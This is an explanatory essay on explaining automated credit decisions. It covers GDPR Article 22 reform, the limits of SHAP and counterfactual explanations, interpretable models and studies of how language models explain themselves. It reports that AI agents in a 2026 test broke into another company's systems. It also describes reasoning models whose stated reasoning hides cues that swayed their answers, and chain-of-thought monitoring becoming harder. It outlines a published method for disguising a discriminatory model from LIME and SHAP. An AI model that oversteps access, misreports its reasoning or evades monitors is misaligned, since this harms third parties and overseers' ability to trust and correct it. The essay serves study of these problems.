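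The legislators may also change Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate package from the one that amended the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the member states' first compromise appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure.

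A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions but loosened one exception. A bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. If that becomes law, banks will find it easier to automate refusals, and more applicants will depend on the GDPR for an explanation. The draft would also let companies refuse access requests if they can show abusive intent, for instance when someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. People use these requests to ask for explanations under the GDPR, so a company might try to portray a persistent applicant as abusive, though it would have to prove that intent.

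The Commission also proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. A scoring firm that received coded files without names might then have argued that the GDPR, including its right to an explanation, did not apply to it. The member states kept the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

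The Council of the EU made its common position official on 21 October in its announcement *Digital rulebook* (2026). In the European Parliament, two committees largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions in a joint draft report, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The two institutions can start negotiating only when the Parliament has adopted its own position, which is expected in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). For now, the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 still applies.

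## Proofs and tests of explanation methods for scoring models

The Court of Justice assumed that a bank can explain 500 decision trees both briefly and accurately. Whether it can depends on how good post-hoc methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches are. Computer scientists have examined these methods with mathematical proofs and by running them on models whose workings they already know. Most of this work concerns tabular data, in which a row of values such as age and income describes each person, so it is directly relevant to credit scores but not to chatbots.

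### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If members join one at a time, the amount each adds to the winnings depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged that amount over every possible order of joining.

In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, which computer scientists call features, and the winnings are the applicant's score. A feature joins when the software sets it to the applicant's own value. For features that have not joined yet, the common version of SHAP substitutes values from a reference group, such as past applicants, and averages the resulting scores. Write v(S) for the average score when only the features in the set S have joined. With d features in total, the share of feature j is

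Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, and v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is what j adds when it joins them. The shares always add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline, which is the reference group's average score.

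With only two yes-or-no features, a reader can work this out by hand. Let A be 1 for applicants with a permanent job and 0 for the rest, and let B be 1 for applicants who have never missed a payment and 0 for the rest. Half of all applicants have A = 1, half have B = 1, and the two features are independent. One bank uses the score f = A × B, and another uses g = 0.75A + 0.75B − 0.5. A woman with a permanent job and no missed payments scores 1 at both banks.

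| Features set to her values | Average score under f | Average score under g |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Under f, feature A adds 0.25 if it joins first (from 0.25 to 0.5) and 0.5 if it joins last (from 0.5 to 1), for an average of 0.375. Under g, it adds 0.375 in either order. The same is true of B, so both banks would send her the same explanation, with a baseline of 0.25, plus 0.375 for her job and 0.375 for her record.

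If she then loses her permanent job, her score falls to 0 under f but only to 0.25 under g. If both banks lend to anyone who scores at least 0.2, only the bank using g would still give her a loan. The shares average over many hypothetical applicants, and different models can have the same averages, so this can happen without either bank making an error in its explanation.

The shares can also mislead an applicant who wants to improve her score. If she has neither a permanent job nor a clean record, she scores 0 under f, and SHAP gives each feature a share of −0.125. A permanent job alone would leave her score at 0, but she might conclude from the negative share that it would help a little.

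The formula g is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. In additive models, the difference between two people's shares for a feature is exactly the difference that the feature makes to the score. Günther and colleagues, who proposed explanation cards, show that this can fail in a non-additive model, using 100 small trees that predict heart disease. When they plotted the SHAP shares for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the shares rose with age. But when they raised that patient's age in the model and kept the other features fixed, the predicted risk fell. The shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, which a plot for age alone does not show.

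### What an applicant reads into a counterfactual

Counterfactuals are easier to understand than SHAP shares, but readers may infer much that they don't state. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She works out that by raising her income to $55,000, she could save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

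A bank has told an applicant only that its model would approve someone aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. She assumes, without noticing, that an even higher income or balance could not hurt her, which is called monotonicity. She also assumes that the advice is stable, so it will still hold if other details, including her age, change slightly. She may even expect similar applicants to get similar advice, which Günther and colleagues call stability around the input.

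Complex models can violate all three assumptions. Günther and colleagues illustrated this with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained it on US census data to predict who has a high income. Even with only 20 trees, the prediction could become unfavourable again if a person worked more hours than a counterfactual recommended. A bank might well avoid such an erratic model, but an applicant cannot tell from the advice whether the bank has done so.

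Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no information about how the model treats anyone else if the scoring function can be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone does not make the counterfactual informative. It becomes informative if the bank guarantees either kind of stability by specifying a range of values within which the advice holds.

### When an explanation rules anything out

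"Informative" has an exact meaning in these theorems, which comes from an earlier paper by much the same group. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, begin with what the reader already knows about the model. Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank uses some decision tree. Her score lets her rule out every tree that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining set F(predict). Her explanation may rule out more trees, leaving a smaller set, F(explain). Now take a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if

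Pr( F(explain) allows fewer combinations of scores on the sample than F(predict) ) > 0

This is a very low standard. An explanation meets it even if it settles something only about people almost identical to her.

SHAP does not meet it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Her shares depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for real or hypothetical people who share at least one value with her. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, such as exact income, so two real applicants practically never share a value. A deep enough tree can then put each of a thousand other applicants into a tiny compartment that contains nobody with any of her values. Someone could give those thousand people any scores and adjust the rest of the tree to keep her shares the same, so she cannot infer anything certain about their scores from her explanation.

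SHAP becomes informative if she knows that the tree has at most K levels of questions. Such a tree has at most 2^K end values, so it cannot give each person a separate one.

This more favourable result is of little practical use to a bank whose model has 500 trees of four levels each. Those trees are equivalent to a single tree of at most 2,000 levels, so the model's depth is limited and SHAP is technically informative to a reader who knows this. But the proof relies on comparing more people than the tree has end values, which means more than eight people for a tree with three levels and a 603-digit number of people for one with 2,000. In the earlier paper, Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to later research.

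A counterfactual can be much more informative if it is proven to be the nearest one. If the bank could prove that the applicant with $14,000 was the nearest one its model would approve, the refused applicant would know that the model refuses everyone nearer to her. This is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, so the paper's earlier title, "Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions", slightly overstated the result. In practice, programs search for an approved point nearby and stop without proving that it is the nearest. For complex models, that kind of counterfactual shows only the outcome at that one point.

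The negative results for SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold no matter what finite number of explanations the reader has. They also hold when the bank is honest and calculates every share exactly.

None of this proves that SHAP misleads most applicants. The theorems cover every model in a class, including absurd ones that no bank would use, and they concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. A SHAP chart may still be a good guide to a particular lending model. An engineer can check by testing the chart's suggestions on the model, and loses little if one is wrong, but an applicant has no access to the model and may spend two years following the advice.

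### Disguising a biased model

A dishonest company can make explanations much more misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models that decided purely by race or gender but still produced harmless-looking explanations.

Their attack exploits the artificial data that both methods use. To explain one applicant's score, LIME creates artificial applicants by making random changes to her details, and obtains the model's score for each. It then looks for a simple linear formula g that minimises

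Σ [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for an artificial applicant x′. The weight π(x′) is larger when x′ resembles the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in the formula g. The coefficients of g are the explanation. SHAP also creates artificial people, by combining some of the applicant's values with other people's. The combinations are often odd, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment.

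Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish artificial people from real ones and used it to disguise a discriminatory model. The model applied the discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to artificial ones. An explanation method that mostly queries the model about artificial people will report the harmless rule.

| Data | Hidden basis of the decision | Real reason lost first place in LIME | Real reason lost first place in SHAP |
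|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% of cases | 84% of cases |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% of cases | 100% of cases |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% of cases | 85% of cases |

These figures are for a harmless rule with a single feature. When the harmless rule combined two features, the attack on SHAP worked less well, displacing race in 67 percent of the cases in Florida and 71 percent in the communities data. The models disguised against SHAP followed the discriminatory rule for only 75 to 91 percent of real cases, because the detector misclassified some real people as artificial, while those disguised against LIME followed it for all real cases.

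Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). An inspector who can read the code might also discover the attack by noticing that the lending model contains a detector for artificial applicants.

### Choosing among defensible explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations in which everyone wants the same thing from those in which interests conflict. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation. A bank that expects a refused customer to complain wants an explanation she cannot use against it, and it can get one without fraud because it controls most of the choices that shape the result.

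The bank can choose the explanation method. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction by a boosted-tree model, and the methods did not all rank the same feature as most important. Engineers who use these tools also get conflicting explanations in their daily work. The bank can also choose among the results of a single method. For a typical black-box model trained on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank could advise a customer to save more without telling her that changing her address would be enough. The Court suggested a counterfactual for CK but did not specify which one.

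Explanations also depend on the choice of model, even between models that nearly always agree. On medical data about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94 percent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression.

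The reference group may be the least visible choice. Suppose a bank's model gives lower scores to applicants from a certain postcode, and the bank calculates SHAP shares by comparing a refused applicant only with others from that postcode. Setting the postcode to her own value changes nothing, because everyone in the reference group already has it. The postcode's share is therefore exactly zero and it drops out of the explanation, although it may have led to her refusal. A bank could defend this choice by saying it compares people with their neighbours.

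Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can prove that one of these explanations is correct. This conclusion is too pessimistic for some questions. For example, the bank can determine with one calculation whether the model would have approved the applicant with a different postcode. The ambiguity arises because the bank chooses which question to answer. A regulator could reduce it by specifying the questions, the reference group and the method.

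Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can query the model ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. This supports Krishnan's argument for testing outcomes. Direct testing does not help the individual applicant, who cannot query the model.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Companies choosing a method can consult the ranking in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). "XAI" means explainable AI, and a model-agnostic method works with any type of model. The paper assessed ten widely used methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE (a program that searches for counterfactuals).

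Each method received one to five points for each of seven properties. Three concern faithfulness: whether the explanation contains only features that influenced the output ("no false positives"), whether it includes all of them ("no false negatives"), and how completely it covers the model's reasoning. Two concern robustness, measured as stability under small changes and resistance to manipulation. The last two are brevity and level of detail.

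A legal expert on the team then judged which properties each provision of the Act requires. Mandatory properties counted in full, preferable ones three quarters and partly required ones half. The team averaged the points within each group of properties and then across the groups. It also excluded methods that do not suit a provision's purpose. DiCE, for example, explains single decisions, so it cannot document a whole system for the technical file.

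Under Article 86, SHAP scores 1 for faithfulness because it has five out of five on both required properties. It scores 0.8 for robustness, with four out of five on each property, and 0.6 for brevity, with three out of five. The average of the three scores is 0.80.

| Provision | SHAP | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical file) | 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (instructions and oversight) | 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 |
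| Article 86 (explanation for the affected person) | 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP to extract rules from a model. Anchors looks for a short if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same result.

The results are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT to propose points for the ten methods, then reviewed the literature and changed every one of those points. They did not run the methods on a common set of models, and they describe the points as meaningful only for comparing the methods on the list. The ranking did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the points, which are at least as uncertain.

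SHAP's four out of five for resistance to manipulation seems generous given Slack and colleagues' results, but it is easier to defend as a comparison with LIME, which received one. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness need more explanation, since the theorems seem to contradict them. SHAP shares add up exactly to the score, and a feature the model never uses gets nothing. In this sense, SHAP described both f and g perfectly. The theorems concern whether a reader could use the explanation to tell such models apart, and here she could not.

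The theorems' standard seems more relevant to Article 86, because the explanation is supposed to help people exercise their rights. Even by Sovrano and colleagues' own definition, a score of five out of five for "no false negatives" is justified only if the reference group is suitable. In the postcode example, SHAP would omit a feature that influenced the decision.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. They did not rank interpretable models that make the decisions themselves, so a bank cannot learn from the ranking whether it would do better without a post-hoc method.

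### Stating where an explanation holds

If an explanation fails because the reader does not know which cases it covers, the provider can work that out and tell her. Explanation cards are meant to do this. Günther and colleagues illustrate them with a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the advice based on the counterfactual is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings would get the same advice.

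The condition about the checking account may be the most useful part, because a sensible person might open both accounts in one visit to the bank and could then lose the approval the advice had led her to expect.

With a single tree, a program can easily find these limits by following the recommended applicant's route and collecting the condition at each question. Anyone who meets all the conditions reaches the same end value. With 500 trees, a program could combine the conditions from every tree, but the resulting range might be too narrow to be useful, though the card would at least show this.

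The card for SHAP is more technical and is meant for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It plots the SHAP shares of the 50 most similar patients, with two lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the program varies a feature such as age. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction. Günther and colleagues, who designed the card, also proved that SHAP becomes informative if the provider guarantees that the shares vary little enough within a stated range.

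A bank writes its own cards, so it could still choose the counterfactual that suits it best. But outsiders can check a card more easily than a bare explanation. An authority with access to the model could enter an applicant with 150 Deutschmarks in savings, no checking account and otherwise the same details, and see whether the model approves. A list of SHAP shares can't be checked this way because it doesn't state which changes would lead to approval.

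### Using interpretable models, and what they cost

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes using models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes post hoc. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one person in ten, Rudin reasons, nobody can trust it for any particular person.

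An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial model whose workings are secret, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

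Rudin's argument about fidelity is strongest against approximations of a whole model. A statement about a single case can be exactly true even if the model is complex. If the bank enters the applicant's details with €150 less in monthly repayments and the model approves the application, that counterfactual is correct, though it may reveal little about other applicants.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate when the data has meaningful features. One example is a model with three rules that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, using only age and the number of past crimes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain an error. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on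 a fixed set of data. The team gained more from being able to read its models, because this helped it find mistakes in the data.

Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. Much of the evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that Microsoft Research developed. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, an EBM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a bank can plot how the score changes with income or debt and read off exactly what each contributed to a refusal. A purely additive model cannot reproduce a score like f = A × B, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, so it loses accuracy if such combinations matter in the data.

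On average, they seem to matter little. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six models on 40 datasets using AUC. For a lender, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Type | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive | 0.9188 |
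| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.9174 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.9168 |
| RuleFit | Rules and linear terms | 0.9118 |
| IAIML-R | Compact interpretable model | 0.9105 |
| IAIML-A | Compact interpretable model | 0.9048 |

The paper was meant to introduce the two compact models, so there was no obvious reason to favour the EBM. However, the EBM owed its lead to 16 artificial datasets. The averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about a tenth of a percentage point on the other 24. Simplicity lowered the compact models' scores more noticeably, leaving them 0.6 to 1.4 points behind the leaders.

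Other studies suggest the same. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which decision trees and rule lists were less accurate than opaque models, but the loss was limited. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared additive models with black boxes in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard that comparison as strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability.

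Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would be. A bank would therefore have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. The study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it does not measure how much worse they perform than black-box models.

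Most of these comparisons use boosted trees or similar models as the opaque alternative, but newer models have overtaken them. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables, can make predictions from a new table without the usual training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averages 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' report on the latest version, describes a clear lead over carefully tuned tree models on a benchmark of 51 datasets. These networks are also harder to understand than boosted trees. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still know very little about how the networks arrive at a prediction.

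The evidence therefore supports Rudin's claim well for the boosted trees that many banks use, but less well for the most accurate models now available. The comparisons used different datasets, so their results can't be subtracted to find the accuracy gap. A bank can measure the gap by training an EBM and a black box on its own loan records, then testing both on later loans that were not used in training. If the EBM scores only a fraction of a point lower, accuracy is a weak reason for keeping a model that the bank can explain only afterwards.

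## Tests of how language models explain themselves

A bank's scoring model might take 20 inputs, such as income and existing debt, each meaningful on its own. A language model reads the whole loan file as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a covering letter and three months of bank statements can run to several thousand of them.

Feature attribution works poorly on a language model that reads applicants' letters. SHAP would give every token a share of the result, but "missed" counts against the applicant in "missed two payments" and for her in "never missed a payment". SHAP also replaces some of an applicant's values with those of other applicants. Swapping in another person's income still gives a plausible applicant, but swapping in single words from other people's letters gives gibberish, and a model's response to gibberish reveals little about how it reads a real letter. There are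 also too many combinations to test. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, but the number for 1,000 tokens has 302 digits, so software can sample only a tiny fraction.

It is also harder to divide a language model's output into shares for each input. A credit score is a single number, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for those that follow. If it writes "Her income is unstable, so I recommend refusal", the largest shares for "refusal" may go to its own words about income, which doesn't explain why it wrote those words.

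Researchers therefore rely mainly on two substitutes: asking the model for its reasons and inspecting the activity inside the network. Reasoning models seem to make asking easy, because their developers train them to write out long reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer.

### Planting a cue

Nobody has a complete record of a model's real reasons to compare with its stated ones. Experimenters get round this by supplying one of the reasons themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in four steps:

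1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, say D. One cue was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was D. Another was that the model had itself chosen D in an earlier conversation.
3. If the answer changes to D, count the cue as having influenced the model. Leave out all other cases.
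4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the stated reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the number of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue, divided by the number of all influenced answers.

A bank could run the same test on a model that reads loan files, for instance by adding a note that a colleague expects a refusal. The method detects only the influences that testers thought to plant, so a model could do well on it and still give explanations that leave out something else in the file that influenced its answer. It can also produce false positives, because extra text may change an answer for unrelated reasons and, with only three other options, some of those changes will be to D by chance.

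### How often the reasoning mentions the cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues could influence language models without appearing in their stated reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue influenced a model, the stated reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

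Young found higher rates of acknowledgement. The 12 models answered 498 exam questions, some at undergraduate level and some written for graduate scientists. The written cues changed 10,276 answers. Young measured acknowledgement in more than one way, as the results for these six models show.

| Model | Reasoning depends openly on the cue (judged by Claude Sonnet 4) | Reasoning acknowledges the cue (keywords first, then three other judges) | Final answer mentions the cue (keywords) |
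|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 69.7% | 82.6% | 28.6% |

The first two columns differ because a text can mention a cue without presenting it as a reason. Suppose the reasoning mentions that a professor favours D, then introduces a fresh calculation and ends at D anyway. A keyword search would accept that, but a judge checking whether the cue is presented as a reason might not. For the professor cue, the keyword-first method gave 97.3 percent and the stricter judge 53.9 percent. Depending on the measure, Qwen3.5-27B looks either almost perfect or wrong in about one case in three.

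Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher rate (74.8 percent, up from 39) to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the rise is not good evidence that the model improved. These rates are useful for comparing models within a study but not across studies.

How often the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the cue depended heavily on the kind of cue. By the stricter measure, the rate was 79.4 percent for an answer key obtained without authorisation, but only 35.5 percent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. This is a problem for a bank, whose files are unlikely to contain a stolen answer key but may well contain last year's decision or a colleague's opinion. Larger models were not reliably better.

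The last column matters most to an applicant, who sees the refusal letter but not the model's reasoning. By keyword search, the reasoning mentioned the cue in about 87.5 percent of cases on average, compared with 28.6 percent for the final answers. Some of this gap may arise because the final answer to an exam question can be very short. But a refusal letter is also a short text that a model would write after its reasoning, and the applicant would not see anything the model left out of it.

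### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network performs a vast number of calculations in parallel, so any short text about them must leave things out. In their cue tests on three small models, the standard method classed at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then looked for signs that those texts had still helped to produce the answers.

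One sign was simple. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60 percent of such cases for one of the models, so the text had been doing some work. They also separated two routes by which a cue can act. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer after a particular question and a particular piece of reasoning. Then, averaged over many questions,

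direct effect = p(question with cue, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written under the cue) − p(original question, original reasoning)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written with the cue present but that never mentioned the cue, and attached that reasoning to the question without the cue. If the cued answer became more likely, the cue's influence must have passed through the text. With the professor cue, the cued answer became more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions.

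The researchers also let the models try again. When the professor cue changed the answer, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the cue was close to 90 percent for Google's Gemma model but below 50 percent for the two Llama models. When the cue was an answer hidden in the question's metadata, more attempts made little difference. The judge that decided whether a text mentioned the cue was poor, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent against the researchers' own labels. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained no word from the cue, and reached the same conclusions.

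Their results are good evidence against the view that a model's stated reasoning has no effect on its answer, but they give a bank little reassurance. If the reasoning passed on a colleague's expectation of refusal without mentioning it, the applicant would read a persuasive case about her income and get no hint of what tipped the decision. She would also have only one letter to go on, rather than sixteen.

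### Models that write less of their reasoning down

Developers also read a model's stated reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity. In tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors did better when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. A monitor needs less from the reasoning than an applicant needs from an explanation, because it only has to find some sign that something is wrong.

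Even this more modest use is becoming harder. AISI, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

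General progress seems to be part of the cause. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models can do more without written reasoning when the base model (the model before its later training) is better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. They call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, already reports a decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models.

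There may therefore be less and less written reasoning to read. If a model makes a recommendation without writing out its steps, a bank can still ask it for reasons, but the model will produce them after the decision. This is a post-hoc explanation, with the added difficulty that the model is explaining itself.

### Looking inside the network

The other substitute examines the activity inside the network instead of what the model writes. At each layer, the activity for a given token is a list of thousands of numbers, one for each unit. These are hard to interpret one by one, because a single unit may respond to legal language, French and the names of rivers. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler program to rewrite the activity as a combination of "sparse features". They are called sparse because only a few are active at a time, out of possibly millions. Unlike the features in SHAP,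 which are inputs to the network, these are patterns inside it.

To find out what a sparse feature represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of these passages concern missed payments, the researchers label the feature "missed payments". The label is their interpretation, and it may be too narrow if passages about missed appointments also activate the feature.

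An attribution graph connects these features for one prompt. The number on each arrow estimates how much one feature contributed to another, or to the next word of the output. The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin".

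A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the model's internal features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an internal step about the state to reach its answer, but it does not show that the graph contains everything else that affected the answer.

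The same study shows that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which was not the method the graph showed.

Inspection can also detect an influence that the text omits. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a simpler tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it most resembles. Words from the professor cue appeared among the top five candidates at some points in reasoning that never mentioned the professor, often near "answer" or "however" or at the start of a numbered step. But they had planted the cue and knew which words to search for. A bank that suspects an effect of race or gender could search in a similar way. Zaman and Srivastava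 cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who changed a model's internal activity to reduce racial and gender bias.

These accounts still cover a small part of what models do. Anthropic's researchers found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly short, and the graphs did not explain how the model chose which earlier words to draw on. In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind judged that most of the available methods still worked poorly on the behaviours that matter most, which involve large models and long chains of thought. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this judgement and gives an example from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems. Outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and the word "interpretability" does not occur in the 91-page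 report by METR, one of the two organisations that investigated. Laboratories use interpretability methods in some of their checks before release, but nobody can yet fully explain from a model's internals why it turned down a particular loan application.

### Justifications for different people

Even when generated explanations are accurate, they might be worse for some groups than for others. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each in two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

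The explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This shows less than it seems to, because Veldanda took the absolute difference within each pair, which can never be negative, so any change of wording counts as a disparity. Two names from the same group might have produced differences too. The signed differences are more informative because they show whether one group's explanations regularly score higher or lower than the other's.

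| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| People in more than one minority group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

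An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Women got longer explanations than men, and Muslims got fewer reasons than Christians, while the differences by race were small and could easily be due to chance. The result for religion comes from only eight scenarios. Four of Veldanda's 25 signed comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Nobody asked readers whether the longer explanations were better. The study is a good reason for a bank to check its own letters, but weak evidence of a general pattern.

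The average difference in length between the two explanations in a pair varied widely by model, from 74 words for Qwen3 32B to 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda limited replies to 512 tokens and removed any hidden reasoning before counting words, so some of the shortest explanations may have been cut off by the limit. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally fully to everyone, did not reliably reduce the differences in length or tone.

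### Whether a lender could send the model's reasons

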